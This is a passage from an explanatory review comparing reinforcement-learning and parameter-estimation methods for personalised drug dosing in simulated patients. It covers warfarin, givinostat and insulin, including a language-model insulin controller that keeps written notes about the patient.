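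The regression method predicted one fixed daily dose from the patient's age and two genes. The reinforcement-learning policy used these covariates and the latest INR. The third method estimated each patient's parameters from the covariates, all INR readings and all past doses, then calculated the doses that should bring that patient to the target.

| Result | Regression | Reinforcement learning | Parameter estimation |
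|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in range on the last day | 47.0% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Median share of time in range | 45% | 68% | 74% |
| Patients above range at some point | 67.1% | 65.1% | 95.9% |
| Highest INR at any time | 7.99 | 29.03 | 4.91 |

The reinforcement-learning policy corrected its doses in response to the INR, which explains its advantage over regression. But it applied the same fixed rule to all patients with the same covariates. Augustin and colleagues attribute the overshoot to this. The first doses had to be large enough for the weakest responders in each covariate group, so they were too large for the strongest. The policy then had to cut the dose sharply to bring the strong responders' INR back down. In one patient it alternated between 12 and 3 mg, much like the memoryless policy in the infusion example.

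At very high INRs, above about 5 in one covariate group and 4.3 in another, the policy increased the dose to 5 mg when it should have reduced it. The agent had rarely encountered such readings in training and had tried very few doses at them. Warfarin's effect can take up to ten days to develop, so an occasional random dose was unlikely to push the INR that high. In a few patients who responded unusually strongly, the feedback failed, and one reached an INR of 29. Training on more varied patients might not have prevented this if high readings had remained rare. Starting some training episodes at a high INR would be a more direct remedy.

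Parameter estimation overshot the range in almost every patient, though by much less. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to using only the most probable set of parameters for each patient, which tended to underestimate the response early on and made the first doses too high. As readings accumulated, the estimates improved and the doses settled at a steady level for each patient. They recommend calculating doses from the whole range of plausible parameters instead.

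Parameter estimation had the full treatment history and the learned policy had only one reading, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inferior in general. Augustin and colleagues mention an earlier warfarin agent that improved when it received several recent INRs. Both methods depended on the same simplified model, which was used to simulate the agent's training patients and to estimate parameters. The trial used a more detailed model with 53 blood components, so it also tested how well both methods worked when their equations were imperfect.

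### Givinostat: one agent for everyone or one for each patient

In polycythaemia vera, a chronic blood cancer, the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Givinostat reduces their number, but too much can reduce platelets or white cells to dangerously low levels. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of training agents to dose it. One agent trained on a varied population of 98 virtual patients, and each of those patients also had an agent trained on that patient alone. The agents usually adjusted the dose every 28 days, and treatment lasted eight months. The benchmark was the protocol clinicians had designed for a planned trial.

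In ten new populations of 98 patients, the population agent brought all three blood measures into range in 77% of patients, compared with 83% under the clinical protocol. About 40% of the agent's patients had at least one episode of severe toxicity, compared with 14% under the protocol. The agent often started treatment at 150 or 200 mg a day, while the protocol started everyone at 100 mg.

The next table compares all three approaches on the population agent's own training patients.

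| Result | Population agent | Individual agents | Clinical protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures in range after 8 months | 75% | 93% | 79% |
| At least one severe toxicity | 44% | 0% | 12% |
| Median days to a stable response | 99 | 47 | 105 |

The population agent did about as well on new patients as on its 98 training patients, so memorisation cannot explain its weakness. Its inputs included the previous dose but only a broad category for each blood measure, so it could not distinguish a platelet count near the bottom of the normal range from one near the top. With so little information, it could hardly tell strong responders from weak ones, especially before the first dose.

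The reward probably explains part of the toxicity. With the original reward, which fell to zero during severe toxicity, the population agent chose low doses and too few patients responded. The researchers then removed this penalty for the population agent but kept it for the individual agents. The difference between 44% and 0% therefore reflects the different rewards as well as the degree of personalisation.

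The individual agents also had advantages unavailable in a clinic. Each was tested on the same simulated patient it had trained on, with no unexplained variation in the patient's response. In effect, each agent had the patient's exact parameters before the first dose, and its success depended heavily on choosing the right starting dose. The results are best read as a benchmark for treatment with perfect information. In a clinic, doctors would first have to treat the patient and estimate the parameters from the response, and the compromise dose causes harm during this period.

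*Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* suggests updating the estimates after each visit and retraining the patient's agent on them. Training all 98 individual agents took 26 days on one eight-core computer, or about six hours per patient if the work divides evenly. Retraining at that speed would fit between monthly visits, but not between glucose readings taken every five minutes. The population agent took 52 days to train, but it needs to be trained only once.

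### General training, then personal training

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their agent first learned a general policy over 1,500 simulated days in the UVA/Padova simulator. A separate copy of the policy then trained on each of ten adults and ten adolescents for 30 simulated days, and the researchers tested each copy on its own patient for 90 days.

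The paper is inconsistent about which patients the general stage used. Its algorithm uses the average patient of each age group, but its description of the experiment also includes the 20 individual patients. If the stage used only the average patients, it was close to training in a uniform-parameter simulator, although insulin sensitivity varied within each patient.

The policy controlled basal insulin (the steady background supply), while a standard calculator set the doses for meals. Every five minutes the agent could stop the basal insulin or deliver 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the patient's usual rate. Clinicians would have to determine that rate in advance. Much of the adjustment to the patient therefore happened before any learning, in the same way that Pascoa and colleagues rescaled the torques of their pendulum policy. A second version of the agent could also deliver glucagon, a hormone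 that raises glucose.

| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | Adults | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard therapy with automatic suspension at low glucose | 77.6% | 55.5% |
| Learned policy, insulin only | 80.9% | 65.9% |
| Learned policy, insulin and glucagon | 85.6% | 78.8% |

Time in hypoglycaemia also fell in both groups. Zhu and colleagues report that control improved during the personal stage, but they do not give final scores for the general policy alone. The benefit of the 30 days is therefore unclear, as is how well the policy would treat a new patient on the first day.

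In the personal stage, a real patient would wear a sensor and pump for a month while the policy was still changing. The policy would choose a dose every five minutes, or 8,640 doses in total, compared with 432,000 in the general stage. The patient would also have to report the carbohydrate content of meals. The agent tried random doses freely in the general stage, when mistakes harmed nobody. In the personal stage it followed its current policy, and a safety rule stopped basal insulin whenever glucose fell below 80 mg/dL, which limits the damage from an overdose but cannot undo it.

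Training on thirty days of data can also cause a new kind of overfitting, in which the policy adapts to an illness or unusual meals during that month instead of to the patient. Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising large weights and suggested retraining only the later layers of the network. The earlier layers seemed to contain rules that should suit everyone, such as stopping insulin when glucose is falling towards hypoglycaemia.

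### Adapting through a written record

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts treatment without changing any weights. Its controller is a general-purpose language model that reads sensor data and operates a simulated insulin pump. The model writes notes on how the patient has responded to meals, activity and insulin. The conversation restarts each day, but the notes carry over, giving the controller a memory that people can read and that can span days or weeks.

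Li and colleagues tested the notes on six simulated cases over seven days. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine time in a narrow glucose range, avoidance of hypoglycaemia and stability.

| Condition | Day 1 | Day 7 | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes deleted every day | 72.6 | 73.9 | 71.1 |
| Notes kept | 73.1 | 80.5 | 74.4 |
| Notes kept, with a daily review and plan | 72.7 | 85.6 | 78.7 |
| As above, with feedback on earlier plans | 74.3 | 86.3 | 79.0 |

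There were no notes from earlier days on the first day, so the 1.7-point spread between conditions that day roughly indicates chance variation. By the seventh day, keeping notes added 6.6 points, and keeping them with a daily review added almost 12. Feedback on earlier plans added a further 0.3 points over the whole week, which could easily be chance. Each case ran only once per condition, and the daily review used additional computation.

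In the main test of 212 three-day tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, the highest of the five language models. OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller that follows fixed rules, scored 71.2, higher than the other four models. The language models made one regular decision an hour, while OpenAPS made one every 15 minutes.

An adaptive controller can misidentify the cause of a patient's response. In one simulation, a girl's insulin repeatedly leaked at the infusion site, so only 15% of it reached her body. The language model replaced the infusion set once, and delivery recovered. When the leak returned, it attributed the weak response to unreported food or changed insulin needs and kept ordering more insulin. It kept her glucose in the narrow range only 11% of the time, compared with 45% for OpenAPS. A leak and low insulin sensitivity both make a dose look too small, but only the leak needs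 a repair. If the leak had been repaired after the insulin orders had grown, the larger doses could have been dangerous.

Li and colleagues did not train the language model in their simulator, so simulator training cannot have stored one simulated patient's doses in the model's weights. That removes the main cause of overfitting discussed here, but all the evidence that the method works comes from simulated patients.

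### Choosing between the approaches

A single robust policy requires the least data from the patient. It is trained entirely in simulation, and researchers can test the exact version that patients will receive. It suits drugs for which one dose works reasonably well for most people, or for which covariates such as weight explain most of the differences between patients. Otherwise, the policy has to compromise between strong and weak responders. Training on the worst episodes, as EPOpt does, can make that compromise safer for extreme patients, but it gives the policy no extra information for identifying them.

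An adaptive policy with memory can do better with little extra burden on the patient, because it adapts using measurements that the clinic takes anyway. Its weights also stay fixed, so all the trial and error happens in simulation. However, it is harder to train, and its first doses are still a compromise. A cautious starting dose with an early measurement reduces the risk if the drug acts quickly enough for the measurement to be informative. With warfarin, the patient may take several more daily doses before the effect of the first is clear.

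Training a separate policy for each patient makes most sense for long treatments with frequent measurements, such as insulin delivery. Thirty days of glucose data contain thousands of readings, whereas eight months on givinostat include only about nine dosing decisions. Each retraining also creates a new policy that nobody has tested on other patients or over a long period. Clinicians would need automatic checks before each update and a way to return to the previous version. They could also compare each patient's results with those expected under standard care, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* does in simulation, because a new policy can improve the average result while harming some patients.

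A robust policy can tolerate a simulator error that resembles the variation in its training patients, but an adaptive policy may turn the same error into a wrong estimate, for example by treating saturable elimination as unusually low clearance. Individual agents depend on the simulator most when they train only on a model fitted to the patient, as in the givinostat study. Training on the patient's actual responses could correct some of the simulator's errors, which is the strongest argument for a personal stage like the one Zhu and colleagues designed. In their study, however, the patients' responses were also simulated.

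Augustin and colleagues expect parameter estimation to work best when patients differ in lasting ways that covariates don't explain. If patients mostly vary from day to day, they expect simple feedback to do better, because yesterday's estimate may no longer apply. Many patients have both kinds of variation, so an adaptive policy should train on simulated patients whose parameters differ from the start and also change during treatment.
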